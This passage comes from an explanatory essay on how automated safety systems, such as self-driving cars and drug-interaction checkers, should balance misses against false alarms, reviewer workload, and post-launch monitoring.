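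A similar problem arises when the car plans for things it can't see. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car joining a main road from behind a building. If it assumes that another car may be approaching at any speed, it can never pull out. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that always allowed for a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead would need a gap of about 45 metres, more than drivers commonly leave. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues argue that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

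Their solution is to plan for the worst reasonable case. For example, the car may assume that hidden traffic keeps below a certain speed. It must also avoid creating unreasonable situations for others, so it should never brake harder than the limit the car behind assumes when setting its distance. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' rule of considering only theories that are still plausible, and it has the same difficulty, because someone must decide what counts as reasonable.

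### The people who receive escalated cases

Checking one referred case takes little time, but checking many can take more time than the reviewer has. Suppose the drug system blocks pairs with two or more flags and refers pairs with exactly one to a pharmacist. With the independent detectors, 10,000 pairs produce about 1,225 referrals, of which 7 involve a real danger. At five minutes each, the pharmacist would need 102 hours to check them all. If she has 40 hours and picks referrals at random, she can check 480 and will find about 3 of the 7 dangers.

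While the other 745 pairs wait for review, the system in effect approves them if the pharmacy hands over the drugs and blocks them if it doesn't, even though the system's designer calls the policy a referral. A designer with limited reviewers therefore has to choose a default for unreviewed cases and decide which cases to review first, for example those with the most serious suspected reactions.

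Needless referrals can also harm other people. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that excess urgency can lead to unnecessary emergency visits and contribute to crowding, which may delay care for patients who need it. We can use the break-even ratio to judge this risk. The one-flag rule adds 171 false alarms for each miss it prevents. Even if we ignore inconvenience and expense, the rule causes more serious harm than it prevents if more than one in 171 of those false alarms leads to a harm as serious as a miss. Such a harm could occur when a crowded department reaches someone too late or a patient goes without treatment.

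Replacing a single model with a panel can sharply increase reviewers' workload. In *DiscernBench*, about 1,600 of the 2,400 cases didn't need escalation. A single model escalated roughly 60 of these on average, while the panel of specialists escalated roughly 450. A department staffed for the single model would need over seven times as much time to review needless escalations.

### What would settle the dispute

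Some of the disagreement is about values, which experiments can't settle. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. They recommend that designers state the costs in plain language and test a system at several cost ratios, because testing only at one default setting can make a good model look unsafe.

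Choosing a rule doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the people responsible for the drug system can say only that a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad. With the independent detectors, the break-even ratio is 171, so they should require two flags. With the lenient detectors it is 2.4, so one flag is enough. Anyone who accepts that range should choose the same rule once they know which kind of detectors they have.

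A fairly small test can tell these two cases apart. Among 300 drug pairs that experts know to be dangerous, only one detector would flag the pair in about 2 cases if the detectors are independent, and in about 127 if they are lenient. The designer would also need a sample of safe pairs and an estimate of how common dangerous pairs are in use.

After launch, the system has to record outcomes for the cases it escalated, blocked, and let through. Escalated cases show how many warnings were needless, but not which dangers the system didn't flag. When the system blocks a prescription, the patient never takes the drugs, so no one can observe whether they would have harmed her. Experts therefore need to review a random sample from each group, including cases on which all the models agreed.

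Finding misses through review is slow because they are rare. Under the two-flag rule with independent detectors, only about 1 in 1,200 approved pairs is dangerous, so a random check of 500 would probably find none. Reviewing more of the pairs flagged by only one detector helps, because about 1 in 172 of those is dangerous, but even 500 of them would contain only about 3 dangerous pairs. Past cases with known outcomes can supply more examples if they resemble the cases the system now receives.
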